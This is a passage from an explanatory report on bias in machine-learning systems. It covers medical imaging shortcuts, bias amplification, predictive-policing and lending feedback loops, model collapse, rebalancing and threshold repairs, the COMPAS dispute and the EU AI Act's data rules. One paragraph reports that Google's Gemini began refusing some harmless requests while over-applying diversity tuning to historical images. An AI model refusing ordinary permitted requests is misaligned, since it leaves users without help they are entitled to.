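| Fluid around the lungs | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

These strong correlations do not prove that the models used the information, because something else about a model's training could raise both numbers. Better evidence comes from experiments that changed how the models were trained. One method trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the model's features, and trains the model to make that prediction fail. The gap between age groups in missed cases of enlarged heart had been about 20 points, and both this method and Group DRO could close it while overall performance stayed similar.

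The fairer models were worse in other ways. On the "nothing wrong" task, models with smaller gaps in errors between groups had larger gaps in calibration, so the reliability of a given predicted risk varied more from group to group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that this conflict is general. Removing the influence of group membership can also be a mistake when membership affects disease, as sex does with breast cancer.

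Microscope slides carry similar information. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.3 million tissue slides from 257,322 patients of a New York health system, covering 25 organs. Averaged over organs, the AUC was 0.83 for predicting sex, 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for self-reported race, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC varied widely by organ. For sex, it was 0.97 in stomach tissue and 0.59 in the pancreas, and for race it was 0.79 in skin and 0.53 in the pancreas.

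Unequal group sizes explained little of this. Balancing the groups in training lowered the average AUC by less than 0.02 for each attribute. Comparing only patients with similar diagnoses lowered it by about 0.01 to 0.02, so the mix of diseases was not the main source either, as far as the diagnosis text could show. Pigment may help the models identify race from skin, but the researchers have not confirmed which features the models used. They also did not test any diagnostic system for unfair errors. Their results show where a model could use a patient's group as a shortcut, so developers of skin or stomach tests have good reason to check for this.

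### Fairness at one hospital and the next

Yang and colleagues then tested their Boston models on X-rays from the other five collections. Models that performed better in Boston also tended to perform better elsewhere, but fairness was far less predictable. Across 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere ranged from −0.50 to 0.98. The correlation was negative in five combinations, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. It was weakly positive in three others.

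A model was trained on X-rays from Stanford to identify those that showed nothing wrong, so a false positive meant that it had judged a sick patient healthy. At Stanford, its false positive rates for men and women were nearly equal. On the Boston images, the rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, so sick women would have been more likely than sick men to go home with a clean result. Equalising error rates for one hospital's patients and equipment does not keep them equal if a change affects one group more than another.

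A hospital that buys a model usually cannot know in advance how moving it to a new site will affect each group of patients. Yang and colleagues therefore looked for signs in the original data that a model would stay fair. They excluded models with poor overall performance and compared ways of choosing among the rest, in 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute. Choosing the model that encoded the least about patients' groups led to smaller gaps between groups in the outside data than choosing the model with the smallest gap in the original data. This fits the idea of a shortcut, since the link between age or race and disease differs from place to place, and a model that encodes less about a patient's group has less opportunity to rely on that link.

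The evidence on race is limited despite the number of models, because only the Boston and Stanford collections record race. The researchers could not check for racial gaps in the other four.

Overall accuracy can also drop when a model is used in a new setting, even if the models that performed best in the original setting still perform best in the new one. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity, the share of healthy people they correctly identify as healthy, on outside data. It recommends local testing before clinical use. Yang and colleagues point out that the US Food and Drug Administration does not require tests on outside data before it clears such a model.

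### Equal scores from different rules

Several rules often fit the training data equally well, a problem called underspecification. The usual test cannot distinguish them, and small choices in training can determine which one a model learns.

Suppose 95% of the patients at one hospital fit a pattern linking age to disease. Model 1 ignores age and is right about 92% of all patients. Model 2 relies on age and is right about 95% of the patients who fit the pattern and 35% of those who don't. Its overall accuracy is

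0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 35% = 92%

Both models score 92% on the hospital's test. At a second hospital, where only half of the patients fit the pattern, model 1 still scores 92% but model 2 scores 65%. If the patients who don't fit the pattern are mostly young, most of the extra errors will be on young patients.

On Waterbirds, with the strong penalty, the two training methods produced models with average accuracies of 95.7% and 96.6%, which many developers would treat as equivalent, but their worst-group accuracies were 21.3% and 84.6%. After the researchers removed the X-ray models with poor overall performance, the remaining models also differed in fairness at other hospitals.

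More test data from the same source would only give a more precise estimate of the 92% that both models score. To tell the models apart, the first hospital would have to report accuracy for young patients with the disease and old patients without it. The second hospital would have to run both models on its own scans, with enough patients from each group to see a difference, and repeat the test when its patients or equipment change.

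## How bias grows: amplification and feedback

A system's outputs can be more skewed than its training data. Those outputs can also influence which data people collect next, what later models learn and how people judge one another, so a small skew can grow with each round.

### Picking the likeliest answer

Suppose two thirds of the cooks in a collection of pictures are women, and a system has to label each cook as a man or a woman. If a picture is too blurred to tell, there is a two in three chance that the cook is a woman. A system that always picks the likelier label answers "woman" for every blurred picture, so women make up 67% of the cooks in those pictures but 100% of the labels. If the system instead answered "woman" at random two thirds of the time, the labels would match the true share, but only 56% of them would be correct, compared with 67% when it always answers "woman". Training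 for accuracy therefore favours the more skewed answers.

Most pictures contain some evidence of whether the person shown is a man or a woman. Suppose the system combines this evidence into a score, and that men's and women's scores each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for men and on a higher number for women.

| Average score for women | Share of cooks labelled as women | Women labelled correctly | Men labelled correctly |
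|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no evidence) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 (weak evidence) | 78% | 88% | 42% |
| 3 (strong evidence) | 67% | 96% | 90% |

The system relies more on the overall proportions in its training data when the evidence is weaker. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) found the same pattern in a neural network trained to judge whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but 53% of the training labels were "more sad". When the labels were otherwise accurate, the network also answered "more sad" 53% of the time. When the labels came from human volunteers, who were right only 63% of the time, it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. When the labels were random, it answered "more sad" every time.

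Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured amplification in a model that names the activity in a picture and the people taking part. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training pictures but 16% of the cooks the model labeled in new pictures. For serving, the share of men fell from 40% to 12%. The model had to guess often, since it correctly named both the activity and a participant or object only about 24% of the time.

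The researchers' measure starts with each gender's share of an activity. For the gender that is more common in training,

amplification = share in the model's labels − share in the training data

For women and cooking, this is 0.84 − 0.67 = 0.17, much larger than the average of 0.05 over 212 activities. The skew grew in slightly under half of those activities. Amplification was larger than average, at 0.072, for activities in which one gender already had at least 70% of the pictures.

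Zhao and colleagues also adjusted the model's scores so that, where possible, men's share of each activity in its labels was within five percentage points of their share in the training data. On test pictures, this cut the average amplification by 40.5% with almost no loss of accuracy. But the share of men among cooks rose only from 16% to 20%, and even a perfect correction would still have left the two-to-one skew of the training data.

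Researchers have since disagreed about how to measure amplification. A model might predict that a cook is a woman because the image shows a kitchen, or predict that a person is cooking because she is a woman. Both strengthen the link between women and cooking, but they need different fixes. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) explains that early measures could not separate the two directions, and that Wang and Russakovsky introduced the first measure that could. It also cites evidence that a popular measure for image captions gives inconsistent results depending on which software turns the sentences into vectors.

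Comparing error rates does not solve the problem. *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that gaps in true positive rates cannot show whether a model strengthened the link between group and answer in its training data, because they do not account for that link. They do show which group the system gets wrong more often, so an auditor needs to measure both amplification and error rates. In the second row of the table, women's share rises by only 11 percentage points, but the system is right about 88% of women and 42% of men.

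### Patrols that create their own evidence

A prediction can also determine where people look for new data. Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime. The police have 100 patrol shifts a month, and patrols record one crime every ten shifts in either district. By chance, the records start with 12 crimes in A and 8 in B.

| | All patrols go to the district with more records: A, B | A's share | Patrols follow each district's share of records: A, B | A's share |
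|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12, 8 | 60% | 12, 8 | 60% |
| Month 1 | 22, 8 | 73% | 18, 12 | 60% |
| Month 2 | 32, 8 | 80% | 24, 16 | 60% |
| Month 3 | 42, 8 | 84% | 30, 20 | 60% |

Under the first rule, B's count never rises because no patrol is there to record anything. The second rule stops the skew from growing but never corrects it. As records accumulate, the 60% figure looks better supported, although the true figure is 50%.

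These results are averages. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) added chance by treating the second rule as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each district. An officer draws a ball to choose a district, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour if the visit turns up a crime. If the crime rates are equal, the long-run share of each colour is random, and its distribution depends only on the starting numbers. If A starts with 12 balls and the other district with 8, A's share averages 60%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

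If the rates differ at all, one district eventually gets every patrol. Suppose a visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. Then, on average,

B's odds among new records = 1.1 × B's odds among existing records

so new records always favour B more than the old ones did. B's fair share of patrols is 52%, but the process ends at 100%. It can take extremely long to get there, however. If each district starts with 100 records, the model's equations imply that B reaches even 60% only after about 14,000 more crimes. The loop runs faster when crime rates differ more or when the software discards old records.

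Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) carried out the best-known study of this loop. As Ensign and colleagues describe it, Lum and Isaac simulated what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used the prediction software PredPol to look for drug crime. They compared its predictions with estimates of drug use from public health data. The predictions moved far from the estimates and kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, which were predominantly Black, according to *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019).

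Ensign and colleagues reused the Oakland data in their urn model. One area had 609 recorded incidents and another had 7, although estimated drug use was only 56% higher in the first. The first area's fair share of patrols was 61%, but over 1,000 simulated days its share went to 100%. Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop because they enter the records no matter where the police patrol. If reported crimes count as much as those that patrols discover, the paper's formula gives the first area about 66% of patrols, which is still too high but much closer to its fair share.

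The researchers propose correcting this by ignoring some of the crimes that patrols discover. If 60% of patrols go to A, the correction discards 60% of the crimes they find there and 40% of those they find in B. In the first month under the second rule, this leaves an average of 2.4 new crimes in each area, instead of six in A and four in B. Adding equal numbers to both areas then pulls A's share back towards 50%. Police can make this correction without changing the software, and in simulations of PredPol it kept patrols close to the right shares, though with a lot of noise.

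The correction deals with unequal patrolling but not with unequal recording. If officers catch a larger share of offenders in one district, as in the earlier example of arrest records, that district will still appear to have more crime in the filtered data. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that crime reports vary by area and type of crime, and that their solution might not work as a result. The correction also can't help a district that patrols never visit. The model doesn't allow for patrols deterring crime, which would change the rates it is meant to learn.

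### Loans that nobody makes

When a lending system rejects applicants, they never produce a repayment record, so the lender can't find out which rejections were mistakes.

Suppose a lender makes ten trial loans to members of a group and continues only if at least eight of them repay. Even if 90% of the group would repay, there is a 7% chance that seven or fewer of the ten do. The lender then stops lending to the group, so it never sees the repayments that would reveal its mistake. A lender that is too optimistic keeps lending, sees the defaults and corrects its estimate, so the errors that last are mostly those that exclude people.

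A lender is more likely to wrongly stop lending to a small group, because it has fewer trial loans to judge by. With 100 trial loans and the same 80% requirement, the chance of wrongly stopping falls below 0.1%. A lender can correct this mistake by approving a few applicants it would normally reject, but it has to accept some losses. Credit histories from other lenders also help, unless those lenders rejected the same people.

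Ensign and colleagues note that the problem also affects hiring, college admissions and predictions of reoffending, where courts learn the outcome only for prisoners they release. In policing, the group that the system judges harshly gets more attention and so produces more records, whereas in lending such a group produces none.

### Models that learn from other models' output

Language models now write some of the text on which later models train. Even a model that has learned every frequency perfectly can lose rare cases this way. Suppose one biography in 1,000 describes a certain kind of person, and the model writes 1,000 new biographies for its successor. The chance that none of them describes such a person is

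0.999^1,000 ≈ 37%

The chance of disappearing is only 0.004% for a kind of person who appears in one biography in 100. Once a case has disappeared, the next model has no examples to learn it from, and the rare cases that survive face the same risk in every generation. If the model also favours likely words over unlikely ones, rare cases disappear sooner.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) summarises the debate about this process. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that repeated training on model output makes models drift away from the original data, which is known as model collapse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that keeping enough human data in the mix can prevent or reduce it. In the example, keeping the original 1,000 biographies guarantees that the rare one survives, but its share still falls from 0.1% to 0.01% if developers add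 9,000 synthetic biographies that all leave out this kind of person.

*Position* (2026) argues that model collapse would most harm marginalised communities and speakers of languages with little data. That follows from the arithmetic, but the paper acknowledges that nobody is sure how common or severe collapse will be.

Proskurina and colleagues measured the effect on men and women. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, and trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, trained on those, and repeated the process for five rounds. In one version it continued the opening words of real biographies, and in the other it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples. (This differs from synthetic data that developers create deliberately to balance groups.)

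After each round, the model read real biographies it had not seen and chose between two professions, such as nurse and physician, for each person. The researchers calculated the equal opportunity gap between men and women for each profession and combined the squared gaps into one score. They also gave the model a general knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Round | Gap score, continued openings | Knowledge test | Gap score, whole biographies | Knowledge test |
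|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text only) | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

In the first version, biographies of nurses became more skewed towards women, and those of professors more skewed towards men. This suggests that training strengthened existing associations rather than adding random errors.

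The researchers conclude that fairness declines before general ability does. The first round supports this, since the gap grew while the knowledge score barely changed, but later rounds support it less well. In the second version, the gap returned almost to its starting point, but by then the model did no better than guessing on the knowledge test, and its accuracy on professions had fallen from 80% to 72%. The researchers also point out that the model kept getting better at predicting its training text, but that text was increasingly its own writing, which is easy for it to predict.

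Training on the human biographies had already raised the score from 10.3 to 13.2 before the model saw any synthetic text. Each round also replaced the previous training set completely, which is a harsher test than adding some synthetic text to a large human collection. The experiment is a good reason to check larger models for growing gaps, but it can't show how large those gaps would be.

### People who learn from a biased system

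People can also pick up a system's bias. Glickman and Sharot showed this with the network that had learned from volunteers to call 65% of the face sets "more sad". Fifty new participants first judged 150 sets alone and chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. The participants then judged 300 more sets. After each answer, they saw the network's answer and could change their own.

Participants changed their answer 33% of the time when the network disagreed. More importantly, their first answers, given before they saw the network's, also shifted. On average, 56.3% of these first answers were "more sad", a rise of 0.84 standard deviations, and the share reached 61.4% in the last of six blocks.

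Other groups received answers from people instead of the network, or were misled about the source. The table gives the average rise in "more sad" answers, in percentage points.

| Actual source of the answers | Participants believed it was AI | Participants believed it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| The network | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| People | 2.5 | 0.9 (not significant) |

The network's stronger bias and its label as AI both made a difference. The network was more persuasive partly because it was more consistent than people, and a consistent bias is easier to learn.

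In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. After they worked with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 percentage points, their answers were too high by 2.7 points, compared with 0.6 before. The effect was small (0.28 standard deviations), but it grew to 5.0 points in a follow-up with more practice. An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were about equally strong.

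The third experiment used images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator that depicted financial managers as white men 85% of the time. Participants looked at six faces and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw the generated images for 1.5 seconds at a time. They chose white men 32.4% of the time before seeing the images and 38.2% of the time afterward. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the rate went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the groups was 0.46 standard deviations.

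Glickman and Sharot replicated the dot and image results themselves, and other teams have found related effects with different tasks. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025), Allan, Azcona and colleagues asked people to choose character traits for strangers shown in photographs. Participants already tended to choose stereotypical traits. Supposed AI recommendations that matched the stereotypes strengthened this bias, and recommendations that contradicted them reversed it. In the second of two such experiments, with 191 people, choices reflected 46% of the bias in the stereotyped advice but only 29% of the bias in the opposite advice. The recommendations stayed on screen while people chose, so this measures influence rather than learning.

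Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested what happens when people stop receiving advice from an AI. They had 175 students diagnose an invented disease from the mix of dark and light cells in a sample. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on every sample with 40% dark cells and correct advice on all the others. Among students who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy, the error rate on the 40% samples was 29% with the advice and still 19% after it stopped. On equally difficult samples with the colours reversed, where the advice had been correct, the error rate after it stopped was 3%.

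Telling students that 20% of the recommendations were wrong lowered their errors on the 40% samples to 13% with the AI and 7% after it was turned off. The difference between the groups was not significant once the AI was off, so this experiment alone is weak evidence that a warning prevents lasting bias. In a second experiment, a general warning did reduce lasting bias. In a third, a warning gave some protection, but people with AI support still made more errors than people who had worked alone.

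There are reasons for caution about this research. In *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) complains that researchers in the field rarely preregister their experiments or share their data, and that few of the results could be replicated. He does not discuss these studies, and Vicente and Matute did preregister their first experiment. Judging faces or cells for a few minutes is also very different from years of hiring or medical work. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that participants in the 528-person hiring experiment described earlier followed biased suggestions up to 90% of the time, but they may have done so without learning the bias.

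Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but their face experiment completed the loop only once, from people to a network and back to people. A second network trained on the last block of answers would learn from labels that were 61% "more sad", compared with 53% for the first network. How much further the bias would grow depends on how long people keep it after they stop using the system, and the researchers leave open how long that is.

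## Repairs: what rebalancing, synthetic data and separate thresholds achieve

Developers who find a gap between groups can change the training data, the training objective or how the system turns scores into decisions. Most of these repairs take the recorded labels as correct, so they do nothing about label bias.

### Adding and reweighting data

Collecting more real examples of a scarce group adds information that rebalancing the existing data cannot. But it is slow and expensive, and it does little when features predict the outcome the same way in both groups. Ceccon and colleagues warn that it can also backfire if the new labels are biased.

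Developers can instead make the existing examples count for more. Suppose the retailer has files on 2,000 suited and 3,000 unsuited applicants from group A, and 1,000 suited and 3,000 unsuited applicants from group B. Oversampling includes each of B's suited applicants three times. Giving each a weight of three has the same effect on the average loss. Neither method adds information about other suited members of group B.

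Synthetic examples are meant to fill that gap. SMOTE, a method from 2002, picks a real example, finds a similar one in the same category, and creates a new example between the two. Given one suited applicant with two years' experience and a test score of 60, and another with four years and a score of 70, it might create a third with three years and a score of 65. A related method, ADASYN, creates more examples where the categories are hard to tell apart.

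Ma and colleagues compared these methods in a simulation with the same four counts as the retailer's files. One version of each repair made all four combinations of group and outcome equally common. The other version, which they call adaptive, searches for a better mix:

1. Start with no added examples.
2. Try changing the amount added to each combination, training a model each time.
3. Measure each model's equal opportunity gap and error rate on real examples held back from training.
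4. Reject any change that leaves the error rate more than one percentage point above its starting level.
5. Keep the change that narrows the gap most, and repeat until the improvements become negligible.

The table gives averages over 200 runs, on test data with equal numbers of all four combinations.

| Repair | Equal opportunity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0 points | 61.9% |
| Equal numbers, reweighting | 23.6 points | 73.5% |
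| Equal numbers, SMOTE | 21.4 points | 75.6% |
| Adaptive, reweighting | 16.7 points | 73.1% |
| Adaptive, SMOTE | 14.5 points | 75.3% |

Training on equal numbers removed at most about a quarter of the gap, and the adaptive search removed about half. The accuracy column makes every repair look better than it is, because half of the test examples were positives, compared with a third of the training examples. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on the original mix may still be more accurate for a population with that mix.

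Exactly balancing the training data does not always give the smallest gap between groups. In the earlier cut-off example, an even mix of suited and unsuited applicants set the cut-off at 0.5 and left a gap of 24 points in true positive rates, because suited applicants in group B score lower. Adding more suited applicants lowers the cut-off. At a cut-off of 0, the true positive rates are 98% for group A and 84% for group B, a gap of 14 points. The average error rate rises only from 19% to 21%, but half of group A's unsuited applicants now pass.

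Ma and colleagues also tried the repairs on real records of US defendants, predicting who would reoffend and comparing results for men and women. Training on equal numbers narrowed the gap, and the adaptive search narrowed it further, mostly in its first step. When they then set separate thresholds for men and women, models trained on equal numbers sometimes predicted worse than models trained without rebalancing. The adaptive versions predicted better than both.

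Synthetic data can't make up for having almost no real examples of a group. In the earlier simulations with a shrinking group B, SMOTE and ADASYN substantially narrowed the gap over most of the range, but their results became unstable as group B approached its smallest size.

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) balanced image collections so that each label appeared equally often with men and women. Models trained on these collections still strengthened the link between labels and gender, as much as models trained on unbalanced data. One possible reason is that pictures contain things nobody labelled. For example, if children appear more often in the pictures of women cooking, a model can learn to associate children with cooking, and then label women with children as cooking.

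### Generators that copy one group badly

More elaborate generators learn the statistical patterns in a whole table of records and use those patterns to produce new records. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such generators copy every group equally well. The test used about 490,000 US census survey records, with roughly ten times as many white people as Black people.

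For each pair of attributes, such as education and occupation, they measured how far the synthetic frequencies were from the real ones. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, on a scale from 0 to 100. If 60% of real people and 50% of synthetic people have a degree, for example, the distance for that single attribute is 10. The table gives the average over all pairs for two generators run without privacy protection.

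| Generator | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, one for everybody | 3.2 | 3.5 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| AIM, one per group | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| MST, one for everybody | 7.6 | 6.9 | 16.0 | 16.4 |
| MST, one per group | 4.8 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 6.3 |

Every synthetic data generator tested copied Black people's records less faithfully. Experiments on invented data pointed to two causes whose effects added together. A smaller group supplies less evidence about its own patterns, and a simple generator may be unable to represent a group with more complex patterns.

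Training a separate generator for each group made the synthetic records much closer to the real ones, but it did not always improve the models trained on them. Andrey and colleagues trained classifiers to predict income from the synthetic records and compared them with classifiers trained on real ones. With a single MST generator, the AUC for Black men was 0.08 lower than with real data. With separate MST generators, it was 0.16 lower. With AIM, it was only about 0.01 lower, whether the generators were single or separate.

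The researchers were copying data rather than balancing it, but the results matter for balancing, which relies most heavily on the generator for the group with the fewest real records. Ma and colleagues' proof includes this cost. The guaranteed narrowing of the gap is

benefit of perfect balancing − C × √(generator error)

where C is a constant, and errors count for more in the combinations that need more synthetic examples. A developer should therefore check synthetic records separately for each group, and test the final model on real people.

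### A fairness constraint in training

Developers can also leave the data alone and change what training tries to achieve. Training for the worst group, described earlier, is one way to do this. Another is to minimise the average loss subject to a limit on the gap:

|true positive rate for A − true positive rate for B| ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest gap the developer will accept. A true positive rate changes only when somebody crosses the cut-off, so it gives a procedure that works in small steps little to follow. A common substitute is to minimise

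average loss + λ × (average score of positives in A − average score of positives in B)²

With λ at zero this is ordinary training, and a larger λ gives more importance to closing the gap.

The limit can substantially increase errors if the model must apply one rule to everybody. In the cut-off example, a limit of 14 points forces the shared cut-off down to about 0. If 90% of applicants come from group A, this raises the overall error rate from 17% to 25%. A cut-off of 3 would also meet the limit, by rejecting 84% of suited applicants in group A and 98% in group B, so the loss has to stay in the formula.

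A constraint also guarantees equality only on the data used to check it. If those data contain 50 suited members of group B and the model passes 80% of them, the standard error of that rate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points, so a model with no gap in training could easily have a ten-point gap among new applicants.

### Separate thresholds

The simplest repair at the output stage is to keep the model and give each group its own cut-off, as Hardt and colleagues proposed. A developer calculates each group's true positive rate at many cut-offs, using labelled data held back from training. The developer then picks the pair of cut-offs that produces the fewest errors while keeping the gap between the two groups' rates within the limit.

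Separate thresholds close the gap in the cut-off example and lower the overall error rate. But real scores are often less informative for one group, and a threshold can't add the missing information. Suppose suited applicants still average 2 in group A but only 1 in group B, and unsuited applicants average 0 in both. To match group A's true positive rate of 84%, group B needs a cut-off of 0. Half of its unsuited applicants then pass, compared with 16% of group A's.

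Ma and colleagues found that rebalancing and thresholds work well together. When gaps between groups were similar, models that had gone through the adaptive search generally kept more accuracy than models trained on equal numbers of examples from each group, probably because the thresholds had less to correct.

The law is often a bigger obstacle to separate thresholds than the statistics. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If the groups in the example were races or sexes, the retailer could not lawfully use separate thresholds, even though they are the most accurate repair. Rebalancing the training data avoids that particular rule, because the finished model applies the same cut-off to everyone. Employers also can't apply separate thresholds to people who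 decline to state their group.

### Why no repair equalises everything

If two groups have different base rates and a developer gives them the same precision and the same true positive rate, their false positive rates must differ. The proof is a few lines of counting.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains p × N positives, and the system correctly flags a share of them equal to the true positive rate. By the definition of precision, each correct flag comes with (1 − precision) / precision false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1 − p) × N negatives gives

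false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate

With a precision of 70% and a true positive rate of 60%, the last two factors multiply to 0.257. A group with a base rate of 50% then has a false positive rate of 1 × 0.257, or about 26%, while a group with a base rate of 30% has a false positive rate of 0.429 × 0.257, or about 11%.

Consider two groups of 1,000 people, one with 500 positives and the other with 300. The system correctly flags 300 people in the first group and 180 in the second, which is 60% of the positives in each. It also wrongly flags 129 of the first group's 500 negatives and 77 of the second group's 700. About 70% of flags are correct in both groups, but the false positive rate is 26% in the first and 11% in the second. A system that correctly flags anyone can equalise all three rates only if the groups have equal base rates or neither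 has any false positives. Otherwise, developers have to choose which rates to equalise.

### The dispute over COMPAS

This arithmetic underlies a well-known argument about COMPAS, a score US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (May 2016) matched scores from Broward County, Florida, with later arrest records. It counted a medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest within two years.

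| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Rearrested, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Not rearrested, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Not rearrested, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the score was biased because, among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. After adjusting for earlier crimes, later rearrest, age and sex, it found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

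Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, replied that the score was informative and classified Black and white defendants correctly at about the same rate. The precision figures support the company, since a medium or high score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest in both groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2016) showed that the unequal error rates result from using such a score on groups with different base rates.

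By the formula, if white defendants had had the same precision and true positive rate as Black defendants, their lower base rate would have given them a false positive rate of 27%. The difference in base rates alone would therefore have produced a gap of 17 percentage points, compared with the actual 21.

ProPublica answered that the score looks very different to defendants it wrongly marks as future criminals. Chouldechova's paper gives this side some support. If a high score brings a stricter penalty, unequal error rates mean unequal punishment, even when the score has no predictive bias.

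The false positive rate also has a weakness, because it depends on whom the police arrest. Suppose they had arrested another 1,000 Black people who posed no risk, and COMPAS had scored them all low. The false positive rate for Black defendants would have fallen from 45% to 29% without helping any of the 805 people wrongly flagged.

The base rates are open to question too. They measure arrests rather than crimes, so part of the difference between 51% and 39% may reflect policing. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in building the dataset had raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorted precision but had little effect on the false positive rates central to the argument.

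ProPublica had good reason to count the people wrongly flagged, because they may wait for trial in jail. But its figures do not show that COMPAS gave different scores to equally risky people. The harm also depends on what a court does with the score. Wrongly offering someone a place on a treatment programme is much less serious than wrongly detaining them.

### Levelling down and overcorrection

A repair can close a gap by making the better-off group worse off. In the retailer's first set of results, the tool passed 405 of 450 suited applicants from group A, or 90%, and 27 of 50 from group B, or 54%. If it rejected 162 of those 405 at random, both rates would be 54% and the equal opportunity gap would be zero, but nobody in group B would gain anything. Passing 18 more suited applicants from group B would also close the gap, with both rates at 90%.

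The size of the gap between two groups does not show whether a repair raised one group's rate or lowered the other's, so a developer should also publish each group's rates. Lowering one group's rate is easier to defend when places are limited, because a job that one qualified applicant loses can go to another. Medical tests have no such limit, so missing more cancers in one group does not help find any in the other.

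A repair can also overcorrect. In February 2024, people who asked Google's Gemini for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 or of America's founding fathers received images that included people of colour. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people, but had failed to allow for prompts that clearly should not produce one. The system had also begun to refuse some harmless requests, which Google had not intended.

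The original aim was reasonable, because a request for "a doctor" leaves the person's race and sex open, and an image generator that always depicts a white man is stereotyping. The same adjustment produces errors when the request is for a particular historical group whose race or sex is already known. The chat models that favoured Black and female candidates in the hiring tests described earlier may be another example of overcorrection, though nobody has established the cause.

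### What European law asks of training data

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for the data behind "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Developers must examine their data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. They must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The amended text is on the European Commission's *Article 10* page.

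Article 10 requires the data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the people the system will be used on and the setting where it will operate. The article does not require equal numbers from each group, specify a fairness measure or set a maximum gap.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, will apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, which the National Law Review says include medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028.

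Checking for bias often requires data on race, health or sexual orientation, which European privacy law restricts. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analysed the AI Act's original exception for this purpose, Article 10(5), as a conflict between non-discrimination law and data protection law. The 2026 amendment replaced it with Article 4a (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 4a*). Developers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They may not pass the data on, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Article 4a also extends the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, but does not require those organisations to look for bias.

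Both conditions are hard to reconcile with the repairs. Andrey and colleagues found that synthetic records may be least faithful for the groups a developer needs to check. Deleting the data makes it harder to repeat the test when the population changes, or to use separate thresholds, which require group data on new applicants indefinitely. Developers can check for sex and age gaps more easily because neither is on the list of sensitive data.

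### Repairs in use

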